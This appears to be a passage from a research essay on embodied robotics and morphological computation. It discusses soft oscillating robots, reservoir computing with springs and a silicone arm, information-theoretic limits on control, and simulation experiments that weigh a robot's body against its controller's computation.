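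Air circuits are slow because moving air through tubes and valves takes time and loses energy. Many robots that use them manage only a few body lengths per minute. A later walker from the same group, described in Advanced Science News' *Walking on Air*, was 3D-printed in one piece and ran on a cartridge of carbon dioxide. It climbed 73 cm of uneven hill in 30 seconds, or about 2.4 cm per second.

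Comoretto, Schomaker and Overvelde (2024), in *Physical synchronization of soft self-oscillating limbs for fast and autonomous locomotion*, avoided this by making each leg its own oscillator. The leg is a soft silicone tube bent double, so that it kinks like a garden hose. The kink obstructs the airflow, and pressure builds up behind it until the kink moves along the tube. A new kink then forms upstream, and the cycle repeats. A steady flow of air makes the tip step about 100 times a second. Four smaller legs joined by short air channels synchronized and carried a tethered robot at 1.1 metres per second, or 30 body lengths per second, about a hundred times faster than comparable robots.

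The robot used energy very inefficiently. Its tether supplied about 85 watts, and its cost of transport was about 1,900, some 600 times Asimo's. Comoretto and colleagues then built an untethered version with two legs of a different design. It weighed 77 grams and moved at 18 cm per second, with a cost of transport of about 11. It carried a battery and electric pumps but had no processor. Each leg had its own pump, and when the robot lay on its back, the legs moved out of step. On the ground they synchronised, because each leg's push affected the load on the other. In water the robot switched to an alternating stroke by itself.

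When this robot hit an obstacle, the contact disturbed the rhythm of its legs and turned the robot. It escaped from a U-shaped trap through a series of these random turns. Comoretto and colleagues concluded that it needed additional sensing to move in a particular direction, so they added two light sensors, each wired to the pump on the opposite side. The robot could then follow a person carrying a lamp. This wiring is about as simple as a controller can be, but the body couldn't have followed the lamp without it.

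Changing what such a robot does usually means rebuilding it. In *Multifunctional Fluidic Units for Emergent, Responsive Robotic Behaviors*, Mousa, Comoretto and colleagues (2025) designed an air-powered unit that can work as a valve, a sensor, a leg or all three at once. Five units in a symmetrical ring made a robot that hopped in place about six times a second, while four arranged asymmetrically hopped forwards at about 0.3 body lengths per second. The same parts also made a crawler that stopped at the edge of a table, because its sensor lost contact with the surface and a valve cut off the air to the legs. The engineers added this useful reflex by moving tubes. Wang and colleagues note that the shape and material of such oscillators fix their rhythm, so a new behaviour may require a new design, and that small differences between parts make many of them hard to synchronise. *Design and development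 of an electronics-free earthworm robot* (2025) adds that most electronics-free robots are complex and hard to assemble compactly from several modules.

### Why very small robots depend on their bodies

A robot the size of an insect may have no alternative to relying on its body. A battery a tenth as long, wide and high has a thousandth of the volume, and the robot can carry little weight, which must also cover sensors and processors. Pérez-Arancibia (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence for Advanced Bioinspired Microrobotics*, argues that conventional designs become infeasible at this scale. Small bodies also leave less time to react. Reynaga and Azizi point out that light limbs accelerate quickly, so a small animal may be off course before its nerves respond.

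RoBeetle, a crawler from Pérez-Arancibia's laboratory, weighs 88 milligrams and carries methanol instead of a battery. The methanol burns without a flame on the platinum coating of a thin nickel-titanium wire. The wire contracts when hot, and a spring stretches it again as it cools. A mechanical system regulates the burning, and feet that slip more easily in one direction than the other turn the back-and-forth motion into a crawl. The design allows a tiny robot to be fully autonomous, but Pérez-Arancibia lists limited or more complicated programmability among the drawbacks that designers of such robots should accept.

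Flying takes more control. The 95-milligram Bee++, from the same laboratory, has four wings that tilt as they flap because the air bends their hinges. The robot therefore needs no motors to tilt its wings and doesn't have to control a very complicated interaction between wing and air. But it still can't stay on course or perform aerobatics without a conventional feedback controller that adjusts how far each wing flaps.

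Small robots are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a body can save in general. Their designers give up computing because there is no room for it, and accept a narrow range of behaviour as a result. A humanoid has room for a powerful processor, so its designers can rely on the body or the processor, whichever works better.

### The cost of a soft body

Softness can also make control harder. An ordinary robot arm has rigid links and perhaps six joints, so six angles describe its position. A soft arm can bend anywhere along its length, so no short list of numbers describes its shape exactly. That shape also depends on what the arm is touching and the weight of its load. Tolley told IEEE Spectrum that roboticists assume rigid bodies with joints because this "makes the math easy" and simplifies control.

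In *Trade-offs in exploiting body morphology for control*, Hoffmann and Müller (2014) weigh the hope that complex bodies will take over the controller's work against the difficulty of controlling such bodies. Control theory works best for linear systems, whose response is proportional to the command. Soft bodies are far from linear, and Hoffmann and Müller call human-like bodies "a nightmare for control engineers". Without a good model, designers have to build several bodies and test each with its controller, and they can't guarantee how the result will perform. The solution may not transfer to another robot, because it depends on a particular body and its surroundings.

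Good models are scarce even for simpler cases. Hoffmann and Müller quote an analysis of insect running, written partly to guide the design of RHex, which concluded that mathematics and simulation could not yet explain the performance engineers achieved by experiment. Araz and colleagues found that a standard muscle model failed to predict a single fibre's force in the first 30 milliseconds after landing. These robots have improved since 2014, but Comoretto and colleagues still saw a need for better design tools.

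A soft body reduces the controller's work when many outcomes are acceptable but increases it when only one is. Brown and colleagues compare the coffee gripper's bag to a hand with infinitely many joints, which the object moves into place and one pump locks. The controller doesn't have to position those joints, because any shape that fits the object will do. The same freedom would be a problem if the task were to put the bag into one particular shape or to push a plug into a socket with it.

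A soft body could raise the training compute a robot needs for precise work. This matters for forecasts because many useful jobs, from assembly to surgery, require particular outcomes. A developer could train a controller for a soft hand instead of modelling the hand manually, but the training would need either many trials on real hardware or a simulator that tracks a deforming body, which takes more computation than tracking a few rigid links.

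## Bodies used as computers, and the dispute over "offloading"

Springy legs and bags of coffee make a controller's job easier, but it is hard to identify a calculation they perform. Two other cases come closer to real computation. In a housefly's eye, the layout of the light receptors takes the place of a trigonometric correction, and in physical reservoir computing, engineers use a soft or springy body as part of a computer. Whether these bodies compute matters to anyone estimating a robot's compute by subtracting the body's share, because the body may not have one.

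### A sine built into an eye

A fly can judge an object's distance by how fast the object moves across its view. Suppose the fly travels in a straight line at speed V, and the object is at distance D and at an angle φ from the fly's path. Only the part of the fly's motion at right angles to its line of sight, V sin φ, changes the direction in which it sees the object, so the object crosses its view at an angular speed of V sin φ / D. Near objects move faster than far ones, but objects to the side also move faster than objects almost straight ahead.

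The fly's motion detectors respond to the delay between an object's arrival at one receptor and at the next. If neighbouring receptors are separated by an angle s, the delay is t = sD / (V sin φ), where D is the object's distance, V is the fly's speed and φ is the object's angle from the direction of flight. In an eye with even spacing, the same delay would mean different distances in different directions, and the brain would have to correct each delay by multiplying it by sin φ. Müller and Hoffmann explain that the housefly's spacing instead follows a sine gradient, with receptors packed more closely towards the front. If s = c sin φ, where c is a constant, the sines cancel and the delay is t = cD / V, so the same simple circuit can serve every part of the eye.

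For example, when a fly moves at one metre per second, an object one metre away crosses its view at 57 degrees per second if it is directly to the side, and at half that speed if it is 30 degrees from straight ahead. With receptors 2 degrees apart at the side and 1 degree apart at 30 degrees, the object takes 35 milliseconds to pass from one receptor to the next in both places. With receptors 2 degrees apart everywhere, the delay at 30 degrees would be 70 milliseconds, and the object would seem twice as far away as it is.

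Franceschini and colleagues analysed the fly's eye in 1992 and built a mobile robot that avoids obstacles in the same way. A modern robot would save very little computation by copying the eye's layout. Each receptor's direction is fixed, so a digital controller could make the same correction by multiplying each delay by a stored number. For 100 pairs of receptors read 1,000 times per second, that takes 100,000 FLOP per second, which is negligible for almost any processor. The layout also makes only this one correction, and only for straight flight. When the fly turns, the whole scene shifts at the same rate, however far away things are.

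### Shaking a body to get an answer

Reservoir computing began as a way to avoid most of the work of training recurrent neural networks, in which signals circulate and so preserve a trace of earlier inputs. The designer sets the connections inside the network at random and keeps them fixed. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the network's signals into an output. The untrained part is called the reservoir, and a physical object can replace it. Researchers have used a bucket of water, for example.

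The object needs a fading memory, meaning that its present state depends on recent inputs, but the effect of each input dies away. A weight on a damped spring has this property. If m is its mass, k the spring's stiffness, d the damping and u the push it receives, its position x obeys mẍ = −kx − dẋ + u. With light damping, the swings after a push shrink in proportion to e^(−dt/2m), so the push noticeably affects the position for a time of roughly 2m/d. The object must also be nonlinear, so that it combines inputs in ways that scaling and adding cannot. A spring that stiffens as it stretches is nonlinear.

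Sensors then read the body's state at n places. If the readings at time t are x₁(t) to xₙ(t), the output is

y(t) = w₀ + w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t).

To find the weights, an engineer drives the body with a known input and records the readings in a table X, with one row for each moment and an extra column of ones for w₀. The desired outputs form a list Y. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors, w = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. A single calculation gives the best weights, whereas training an ordinary neural network proceeds in small steps and can get stuck at a poor solution.

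In *Towards a theoretical foundation for morphological computation with compliant bodies*, Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2012) gave this method a mathematical basis. They showed that a large and varied enough set of damped springs, read by a small neural network, can approximate any transformation of an input signal, provided the transformation has fading memory and doesn't change over time. The theory doesn't give the number of springs a task needs. Their evidence for networks of nonlinear springs read by a weighted sum alone came from simulations.

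Hauser and colleagues' main example had 30 masses joined by 78 springs with random stiffness and damping. The input pushed some of the masses, and the readings were the lengths of the springs. In one test, the input was the path of a two-jointed robot arm's tip as it drew a figure of eight, and the output had to be the torques at the joints. Regression on the tip's coordinates failed, but regression on the spring lengths succeeded. The result covers only that path at that speed, not arm control in general. It didn't depend on a lucky choice of springs, since even the worst of 400 networks generated at random by the same recipe had a mean squared error below 0.001. But the springs had to differ from one another. When they gave every spring in the best network the same properties, the error was 7,600 times higher.

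One body can also serve several purposes at once. After training on 45 seconds of data, the same 78 springs imitated three different mathematical systems simultaneously, with a separate set of weights for each.

Walking needs a rhythm that continues without an outside signal, but a body with fading memory comes to rest when its input stops. In *The Role of Feedback in Morphological Computation with Compliant Bodies*, Hauser, Ijspeert and colleagues (2012) concluded that feeding the output back into the body is necessary and sufficient for such rhythms. In simulation, spring networks with this feedback produced motor patterns for four gaits of a four-legged animal.

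### A silicone arm in a water tank

These springs existed only in a computer simulation. *A soft body as a reservoir* (Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues, 2013) tested the same idea on a simulated octopus-like arm. *Information processing via physical soft body* (Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues, 2015) used a real arm, a 45 cm silicone cone hung in a tank of water. A motor swung the arm's base from side to side, and ten sensors along its length measured how it bent. The motor command was the input, and a computer read the sensors about every 0.03 seconds.

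The arm had to imitate five standard test equations, whose outputs depend on the last 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 time steps. The researchers fitted the weights on 5,000 steps, or about two and a half minutes of movement, and tested them on the next 5,000. The arm did better in every condition than a regression on the motor command alone, so its movement contributed something. The advantage was small on the easiest equation, which needs little memory. The plain regression failed on the harder ones, while the arm did relatively well, though its accuracy fell as the equations depended on more past steps. Twenty steps take only 0.6 seconds, so the arm's useful memory lasts a fraction of a second.

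Nakajima and colleagues also compared the arm with a digital reservoir of ten nodes. The digital reservoir performed better than the arm in every condition when its settings were tuned, but its average performance over a wide range of settings was sometimes no better than the arm's. Nakajima, Hauser and colleagues later made fuller use of the arm's movements through a technique called multiplexing. *Exploiting the Dynamics of Soft Materials for Machine Learning* (2018) reports that this approach matched or outperformed conventional methods on two benchmarks.

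In the 2015 experiment, a digital computer still generated the motor commands, recorded the sensor readings, calculated the weights, and worked out the weighted sum at every step. The arm also worked with only a narrow range of input signals, because faster ones overheated the motor and slower ones bent the arm too little to measure. If a working robot's arm picked something up, it would bend differently, and weights fitted to the empty arm might no longer give the right answers. Müller and Hoffmann point out that bodies of human size are slow and noisy as computers. In 2025 Hoffmann still described such systems as demonstrators rather than practical technology.

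Reservoir computing reduces training compute because it leaves the reservoir untrained and fits only a regression. With 5,000 rows and 11 columns, that regression takes on the order of a million operations, which is very little for training even a small network. The ten-node digital reservoir uses the same regression on a table of the same size, so the silicone body saves no more training compute than software does.

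### Whether anything moves into the body

Müller and Hoffmann sort the examples into bodies that make control easier, bodies that make perception easier, and bodies that compute. Walkers, gecko feet and the coffee gripper belong to the first group, and the fly's eye belongs to the second. Of the cases they studied, only physical reservoirs counted as bodies that compute.

They base this on a test proposed by Horsman and colleagues in 2014. Someone uses a physical system as a computer if they already have a reliable theory of the system, encode a problem in its state, let it run, and decode its final state as the answer. A slide rule passes this test, but a passive walker fails because walking is itself the goal and nobody reads an answer from its legs. The fly's eye is a borderline case because it transforms its input in a well-defined and useful way, but does so while sensing the world rather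 than solving an abstract problem someone has given it.

On this view, it is misleading to say that a good body "offloads" computation from the brain. Müller and Hoffmann give the example of a steam engine's governor, which regulates the engine's speed mechanically. A computer could measure the speed and set the valve instead, but that doesn't make the governor a computer. If it did, almost every physical process would be computation and the word would be useless. They add that describing the body's role as computation weakens the case for embodiment. Advocates of embodiment want to show that bodies are indispensable, but an ordinary computer could do the same computation.

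Miłkowski (2018), in *Morphological Computation*, agrees that walkers don't compute but rejects this test. It is too loose because an analyst free to choose how physical states stand for abstract ones can match almost any object to a simple program. It is also too strict because it requires a user, yet a computer-guided missile would still be computing after it killed everyone who could read its output. Miłkowski prefers to say that a mechanism computes if its function is to process information that a different medium could carry equally well. A thermostat's signal can be a voltage or a pulse of light, but nothing can replace gravity in a walker. By this standard, many sense organs and all physical reservoirs compute, but in the same sense as any other machine that computes. Miłkowski therefore calls morphological computation as a broad category "either confusing or trivial".

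His most useful point for forecasters is that a good body may remove the need for a calculation without performing it. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song, and her ears are highly directional and respond mainly to sounds between 4 and 5 kHz. A robot with an ordinary microphone would pick up everything from 20 Hz to 20 kHz and have to filter out most of it by calculation. With ears like a cricket's, it would have little to filter. Likewise, the housefly's eye makes the multiplication by sin φ unnecessary.

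Miłkowski also doubts that bodies provide free computing power, even when they do compute. The roboticist Chandana Paul designed a robot whose mechanics carry out the logical operation XOR, but electronics would do this faster and with less energy. One exception is a system of n particles that all interact, which takes about n² operations per step to simulate, while the real particles interact all at once. But this helps only someone who wants to know what those particles will do, and it isn't clear how often a robot's controller needs that kind of answer.

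### What the defenders want from the idea

Some defenders of the concept use it for purposes where the amount of computing a robot saves hardly matters. Rorot (2022), in *Counting with Cilia*, argues that Müller and Hoffmann assume that nothing computes unless its states represent something to a user. Without that assumption, the fly's eye and the reservoir both count as bodies that process information. Rorot wants the concept mainly for biology, especially for morphogenesis, in which cells build or regrow the shape of an organism. Some developmental biologists already study this as computation. The objections to offloading don't affect this use, because a single cell has no brain to offload from. It also doesn't matter for this use whether the cells' work can be expressed in FLOP.

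Pitti, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Informational Embodiment*, come closer to offering a unit of measurement. They start from the fact that animals move accurately with imprecise muscles and senses, while most robots depend on precise parts. They propose treating the body as a communication channel and measuring it by its entropy, here the logarithm of the number of states it can take. A precise motor with 1,024 positions is then equivalent to ten on/off motors (2¹⁰ = 1,024) or five motors with four positions each. Contact with objects reduces the number of states. Three fingers with three positions each have 27 combinations when they move freely, but perhaps only three when they hold an object together. Pitti and colleagues expect soft robots to surpass conventional ones in the long run if engineers design them to process information well, though they concede that few algorithms can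 exploit such constraints.

In a 2025 comment on this paper, Hoffmann accepts that efficient coding may explain a good deal about sense organs, but argues that it is a poor guide to movement. Maximising entropy means removing redundancy, but animals owe much of their robustness to having more muscles and joints than a task requires. Counting discrete states also leaves out the continuous interaction between body and surroundings. He would rather measure how well a robot does its task and use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find ways to exploit the body. He suggests that information theorists test their approach by trying to explain or design a passive walker.

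The many-legged robots that cross rubble without sensors support Hoffmann's point about redundancy, since extra legs made them more reliable. But their designers got the idea from Shannon's work on noisy channels, so Hoffmann's broader doubt that information theory will help much in designing bodies seems too strong. The theory has already helped with at least one kind of robot, although the part that helped was about adding redundancy.

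### Why there is no exchange rate

Pfeifer and Bongard, who popularised the idea of morphological computation, were unsure how to measure it. In a passage that Miłkowski quotes, they ask "how much computation is really done by a spring in the joint" and then wonder whether this is the right question. If the spring computes nothing, no FLOP have moved into it. A forecaster who starts from an estimate of the brain's computing power can't deduct a standard amount for springs in the legs.

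The bits that Pitti and colleagues count allow comparisons between one set of motors and another, but they don't supply the missing rate, because a bit is not an operation. Choosing one of 1,024 positions takes ten bits whether the controller looks the answer up in a table or performs a billion operations to plan it.

Even a body that does compute has no single value in FLOP. One of the systems that the 78 springs imitated is the equation

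y[k+1] = 0.4y[k] + 0.4y[k]y[k−1] + 0.6u[k]³ + 0.1,

where u is the input and k counts the time steps. A computer that knows the equation needs nine operations per step. The weighted sum of 78 spring lengths takes 155, so a robot with real springs would do more arithmetic than one that used the equation directly. Simulating the springs takes about 2,000 operations per step, assuming 25 for each spring. Someone could cite nine or 2,000 as the amount of computation the springs perform, and neither figure is the amount they save. The springs would be worth having only if nobody knew the equation, and then their value would depend on the best digital alternative.

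For the silicone arm, that alternative is the tuned ten-node reservoir, which was more accurate than the arm. The reservoir needs perhaps 300 operations per step, or 10,000 per second, so an A100 chip at its rated speed could run about 30 billion of them at once. On these tasks, the arm could replace only a trivial amount of computing.

A good body can still save computation, sometimes a great deal. The amount depends on the task, the required performance and the quality of the controllers, so researchers have to measure it case by case.

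## The least information a controller needs, and how the body lowers it

Nobody can express what a spring does in FLOP, but engineers can calculate the least information, in bits, that a controller must receive to keep a machine stable. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and R bits can distinguish 2ᴿ cases. A good body can lower this minimum, sometimes to zero.

### Counting messages

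Take a single quantity x, such as how far a robot leans from its balance point, that changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t).

Here u is the controller's command and a is a fixed number that depends on the machine. If a is 2, an error doubles at every step unless a command corrects it. Under the data-rate theorem, no controller can keep x within bounds if it receives fewer than log₂|a| bits per step on average. Tatikonda and Mitter proved one of the more general versions. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) covers systems subject to random disturbances. The minimum holds for every way of encoding the measurements and choosing the commands, so a faster computer can't lower it.

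The proof is mostly counting. Let a be positive, and let x start somewhere in an interval of width L. Over T steps the controller receives RT bits, so it can choose among at most 2ᴿᵀ sequences of commands. Each sequence shifts all the possible values of x by the same amount, while the machine's own motion multiplies the distances between them by aᵀ. A sequence can therefore bring x into a target of width W only from starting points within W/aᵀ of one another. Together the sequences must cover the whole starting interval, so 2ᴿᵀ × W/aᵀ must be at least L, and W must be at least L × (a/2ᴿ)ᵀ. If 2ᴿ is smaller than a, W grows without limit as T increases.

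*Control Capacity* (2017) illustrates this by treating x as a stack of binary digits. When a is 2, every digit moves up one place at each step, and a digit that was too small to matter rises above the noise. The controller has to cancel one digit per step, which requires knowing whether that digit is 0 or 1.

Controllers can get very close to the minimum. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) show that if a controller receives one message per step from a fixed list, the shortest list that works has a + 1 messages, with a rounded down to a whole number. For a between 1 and 2, the sensor only has to report whether x is positive or negative. Suppose a is 1.5, x lies between −4 and 4, and disturbances add at most 1 in either direction. If the sensor reports "positive", x lies between 0 and 4, and without a command or disturbance it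 would lie between 0 and 6 after the next step. A command of −3 shifts that range to between −3 and 3, and the disturbance widens it to between −4 and 4 again, so the process can repeat indefinitely. If larger shocks sometimes occur, the sensor must occasionally use its one bit to report whether x has left the expected range.

If a is smaller than 1 in magnitude, errors shrink without any command and the minimum is zero. When several quantities describe a machine, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the multipliers above 1. McGeer's walker needs no information to keep its gait steady because all three of its multipliers are below 1. The theorem comes from research on controlling machines over limited communication links. Using it to compare bodies is an inference, but a small one, because changing the body changes a.

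### A pendulum one metre long

In a machine that moves continuously, errors grow exponentially at some rate λ per second. The controller then needs at least λ / ln 2 bits per second, according to *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016).

An inverted pendulum one metre long, with all its mass at the top, is a crude model of a person or robot standing up. Close to upright, its angle θ obeys θ̈ = (g/l)θ, where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length. Errors therefore grow at a rate of √(g/l) = √9.81, or about 3.1 per second, which means they double every 0.22 seconds. The controller needs at least one bit (one yes-or-no answer) per doubling, which is 3.1 / ln 2, or about 4.5 bits per second.

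This number depends on the body. A pendulum four metres long needs half as many bits per second, and one of 25 centimetres needs twice as many. If the same rod hangs below its pivot, friction damps its swings and it needs none. A robot with broad feet also needs none if pushes are too small to tip it onto an edge.

In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019) tested the theorem on a real pendulum, an 18 cm plywood sheet that two propellers kept upright. Its errors grew at a rate of 7.32 per second, which gives a minimum of 10.56 bits per second, but the messages to the controller contained as few as 8.66 bits per second. The sensor sent a message only when the error in the controller's estimate reached a threshold, so the timing of the message also carried information, and the theorem still held. Longer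 delays in the link made the timing less informative, so the messages had to grow from 1 bit each to 7 when the maximum delay rose from 6 to 15 milliseconds. The sensor sent nothing about a second component of the pendulum's motion, in which errors shrink.

The formula is exact only for linear systems, but a linear equation is a good approximation for the plywood pendulum because the pendulum stayed within 0.2 radians of upright. For nonlinear machines, holding a position and recovering from any starting state are different problems, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (Dubnov, 2026) studies a simulated walker with four limbs and uses the theorem only as motivation, since the theorem's formula does not necessarily give the threshold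 for such a machine. Dubnov adds that a damaged machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path. So 4.5 bits per second is the least a controller needs to keep the pendulum from falling over, and a robot that has to do something useful while it stands will need more.

### What sensing can add

A second result covers nonlinear systems too. It measures uncertainty by entropy, so a system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has three bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

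reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered.

The first term on the right is the most entropy that any fixed action can remove from the system when the controller has no information about the system's state. The second term is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller, which measures how much the sensor readings reduce the controller's uncertainty about that state. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy.

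For example, a part may lie in any of eight equally likely positions on a tray. A gripper's sloping jaws push the part into one of four notches, each of which collects parts from two neighbouring positions. Closing the gripper leaves four possible positions, so the jaws remove one bit of uncertainty without a sensor. If a sensor reports which half of the tray holds the part, the arm can move parts from the right half to the matching place on the left before the jaws close, which leaves only two possible positions. The jaws still remove one bit, and the sensor allows the arm to remove another. No program could do better in a single move with this gripper and sensor. Jaws that funnelled all eight positions into one notch would remove all three bits, and the sensor would be unnecessary.

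Touchette and Lloyd use an even simpler example, a binary digit that the controller can leave alone or flip. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, flipping the digit blindly doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but a perfect sensor lets the controller set it to 0 every time. Their *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time. This sensor provides 0.53 bits of information, and the controller can remove exactly that much uncertainty. They also explain there that the open-loop term has to be the largest reduction possible across all starting distributions, because a sensor reading may narrow the possibilities to a set on which some action works unusually well.

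For an unstable machine, the open-loop term is negative. When a is 2, uncertainty grows by one bit per step even under the best fixed command, so the controller must gather one bit per step to hold it steady. The data-rate theorem gives the same minimum. For McGeer's rimless wheel, which keeps 68 percent of an error at each step, the term is positive, and each impact removes about 0.56 bits of uncertainty about the wheel's energy.

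The open-loop term includes both the body's contribution and whatever the motors achieve under a fixed program. For a robot such as RHex, which runs to a fixed rhythm, it would reflect the combined effect of the legs and the rhythm. Touchette and Lloyd come close to equating the term with the body's contribution when they remark that the binary digit would need no sensor if the controller had an action that forced both values into one, but they were not writing about robot bodies.

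Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, measures the information a decision requires by the mutual information between an agent's situation and its action. An agent that behaves the same way everywhere needs none. In one example, an agent on an 11-by-11 grid can move north, south, east or west, and stays put if it moves into a wall. If the goal is the north-east corner, the agent will get there by moving north and east at random, because the walls prevent it from overshooting. That policy fails if the goal is in the centre. Using the same kind of measure, Riegler, Polani and Steuber (2021), in *Embodiment and its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density*, found that navigation took significantly more information when the agent's actions were mislabelled, which is how they modelled a body that fits its world badly.

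### Disturbances and goals

A body can cancel a disturbance only after the disturbance reaches it, as a push, a bump underfoot or an object pressing on its fingers. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, described two extremes of defence in a 1956 passage reprinted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 9* (2019). At one extreme, a tortoise's shell passively blocks blows and bites, while at the other, a fencer without armour must get information about the coming thrust, prepare for it and parry.

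Springy legs are like the shell in this respect. They can absorb the shock of stepping into a hole, but a hole two metres ahead exerts no force on them, so a robot needs a sensor to walk around it. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) used the amount of task-relevant information a robot's sensor provides to derive an upper bound on how well the robot can perform a task. They calculated this bound for tasks including catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor.

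The same problem arises with instructions. If a person is equally likely to ask for any of 1,024 objects, the request carries ten bits. A controller that receives only nine of them can distinguish only 512 cases, so the robot will fetch the right object at most half the time. A better hand might drop fewer objects, but it can't raise that limit because it provides no information about which object the person wants.

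A flat floor is the same in every direction, so no mechanical effect turns a robot back to its course after a bump deflects it. For its heading, a is exactly 1. Steering still needs some information, even though the logarithm of 1 is zero, because small deflections add up over a long walk. The rule Kostina and colleagues proved requires two possible messages here, and a single possible message would carry no information. The body can keep the robot upright, but the robot needs a sensor to hold its course and a goal to set it.

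The necessary circuit can be tiny, as in Comoretto's lamp-following robot, but that robot's wiring also fixed its goal. If it had to follow the lamp on some days and avoid it on others, it would need a mechanism to receive the instruction and switch the connections.

### Few bits can take many operations

The theorems set a minimum on how much information must reach the controller, but not on how much computation it takes to extract that information from raw measurements.

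The one-metre pendulum can be balanced using a camera or using sensors that measure its motion much more directly. A colour camera with 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 images a second produces about 220 million bits per second, while balancing requires 4.5 bits per second. If a neural network uses a billion operations to find the pendulum's angle in each image, it uses 30 billion FLOP per second, or nearly 7 billion operations per required bit. With a tilt sensor and a gyroscope, 20 operations per reading and 100 readings per second add up to 2,000 FLOP per second. Khojasteh and colleagues used sensors of this sort, with a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, as the controller. The camera method uses 15 million times as much computation, although the minimum information is the same for both.

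A body that balances by itself would therefore save 30 billion FLOP per second in one robot and 2,000 in the other. It might save almost nothing in a robot that has to process camera images anyway to find a cup or avoid a child. This seriously limits the savings in general-purpose robots. The jobs a body can take over, such as damping a wobble, often need little computation when the robot has suitable sensors. The body can't take over recognising objects or following instructions, which usually need far more.

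*A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2014) counts a controller's parameters instead of bits, which comes closer to measuring computation. A general-purpose model that can represent every possible control policy needs an exponential number of parameters. A much smaller model designed around the body's constraints can still produce every behaviour the robot is capable of. Montúfar and colleagues tested this on a six-legged walking machine and found that the predicted controller size was close to the minimum. But the theory gives only a sufficient controller size, and a small controller may still need many trials to learn a gait.

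## Experiments that trade the body against the controller

Theory can give the minimum information a controller needs, or a controller size that is certain to be enough, but researchers have to run experiments to find out how well a particular robot would perform with less. Some replace a robot's controller with a much simpler one and measure what the robot can still do. Others change the body and measure how much training a new controller needs. Nearly all work in simulation, where they can make a new body in moments.

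### Taking the trained controller away

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, ran the most direct of these experiments, on simulated robots made of blocks. Each robot fits in a flat five-by-five grid, where each cell is empty or holds a rigid block, a soft block, or an actuator that stretches and shrinks horizontally or vertically. The robot moves only by changing shape and pushing against the ground. The three tasks were walking on flat ground, carrying a box, and going down a staircase. The reward was the distance the robot covered. In the carrying task, it also included the distance the box travelled, with a penalty for dropping it.

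An evolutionary search designed the bodies. It started with 12, trained a separate neural network to control each one for 600,000 time steps, kept the better half, and replaced the rest with mutated copies. After eight such rounds it had trained 60 robots. Zhang repeated the search many times, then removed the networks and drove each actuator with a wave:

aᵢ(t) = 1 + 0.5 sin(2πft + pxᵢ + qyᵢ + φ)

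Here aᵢ is the commanded length of actuator i, as a multiple of its resting length, and xᵢ and yᵢ are its position in the body. Only four numbers can vary: the frequency f, the starting phase φ, and p and q, which determine how the wave travels across the body. The wave does not depend on any sensor readings. A random search tuned it by trying 48 settings for 500 time steps each and keeping the best. Each search took 24,000 steps, 4% of the training each network received. Zhang averaged the results of three searches for each body.

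For 119 of the bodies, Zhang also tested two even simpler controllers, one that holds every actuator at a constant length and one that moves them all in unison. The median rewards were as follows.

| Controller | Walking | Carrying a box | Descending stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant length | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| All actuators in unison | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Travelling wave | 2.96 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
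| Trained network with sensing | 6.81 | 1.06 | 3.62 |

The median reward with the wave was 43 percent of that with the trained networks in walking, and half of it on the stairs. In carrying, the wave did as well as the networks, but the networks had not finished learning, so sensing may still help a robot carry a box. When Zhang retrained eight of the walking robots for different lengths of time, their median reward rose from 4.36 after 300,000 steps to 9.26 after 1.2 million. Longer training would probably have widened the gap between the networks and the wave.

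The bodies differed greatly in how much they depended on their networks. Two of the walkers earned almost the same reward with their trained networks, 10.58 and 10.60, but with the wave one earned 5.93 and the other 2.12. Across 874 bodies, the reward with a trained network explained only 39 percent of the variation in the reward with the wave in walking, 33 percent in carrying and 10 percent on the stairs. Geometric features, such as the height of the actuators or the width of the base, did not predict the reward with the wave.

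The ranking of bodies also depends on the wave. Zhang first used a wave that timed each actuator by its number in a list, so renumbering the actuators changed a body's score. Timing them by position fixed this. The two walkers swap places under the old wave, where the body that does better under the new wave scores 1.66 and the other scores 2.06. Across all the bodies, the rank correlation between the two waves was between 0.50 and 0.63, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Removing just the vertical part of the new wave also reordered the walkers considerably, but adding a second, faster wave mostly preserved the order. The score therefore describes a body paired with a type of controller and doesn't measure the body's share of the work.

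Zhang excluded a jumping task because no random body made any forward progress without feedback. That was reasonable for comparing bodies, since all would have scored about zero. But the medians cover only tasks in which a rhythm without feedback produces some progress, so they overstate what bodies can generally do without sensing. A body evolved for jumping might still do better than a random one.

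For a forecast, it matters whether the bodies that do well without feedback can also manage with smaller networks. Zhang tested this on bodies the search had selected for open-loop performance. With a linear policy, the simplest kind, they kept 73 percent of the reward they earned with a full network, while bodies selected in the ordinary way kept 66 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the search had used the old wave and there were few independent runs, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect. It shows that bodies differ in how much they need feedback, but not that the less dependent ones need less training compute.

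### Counting a controller's operations

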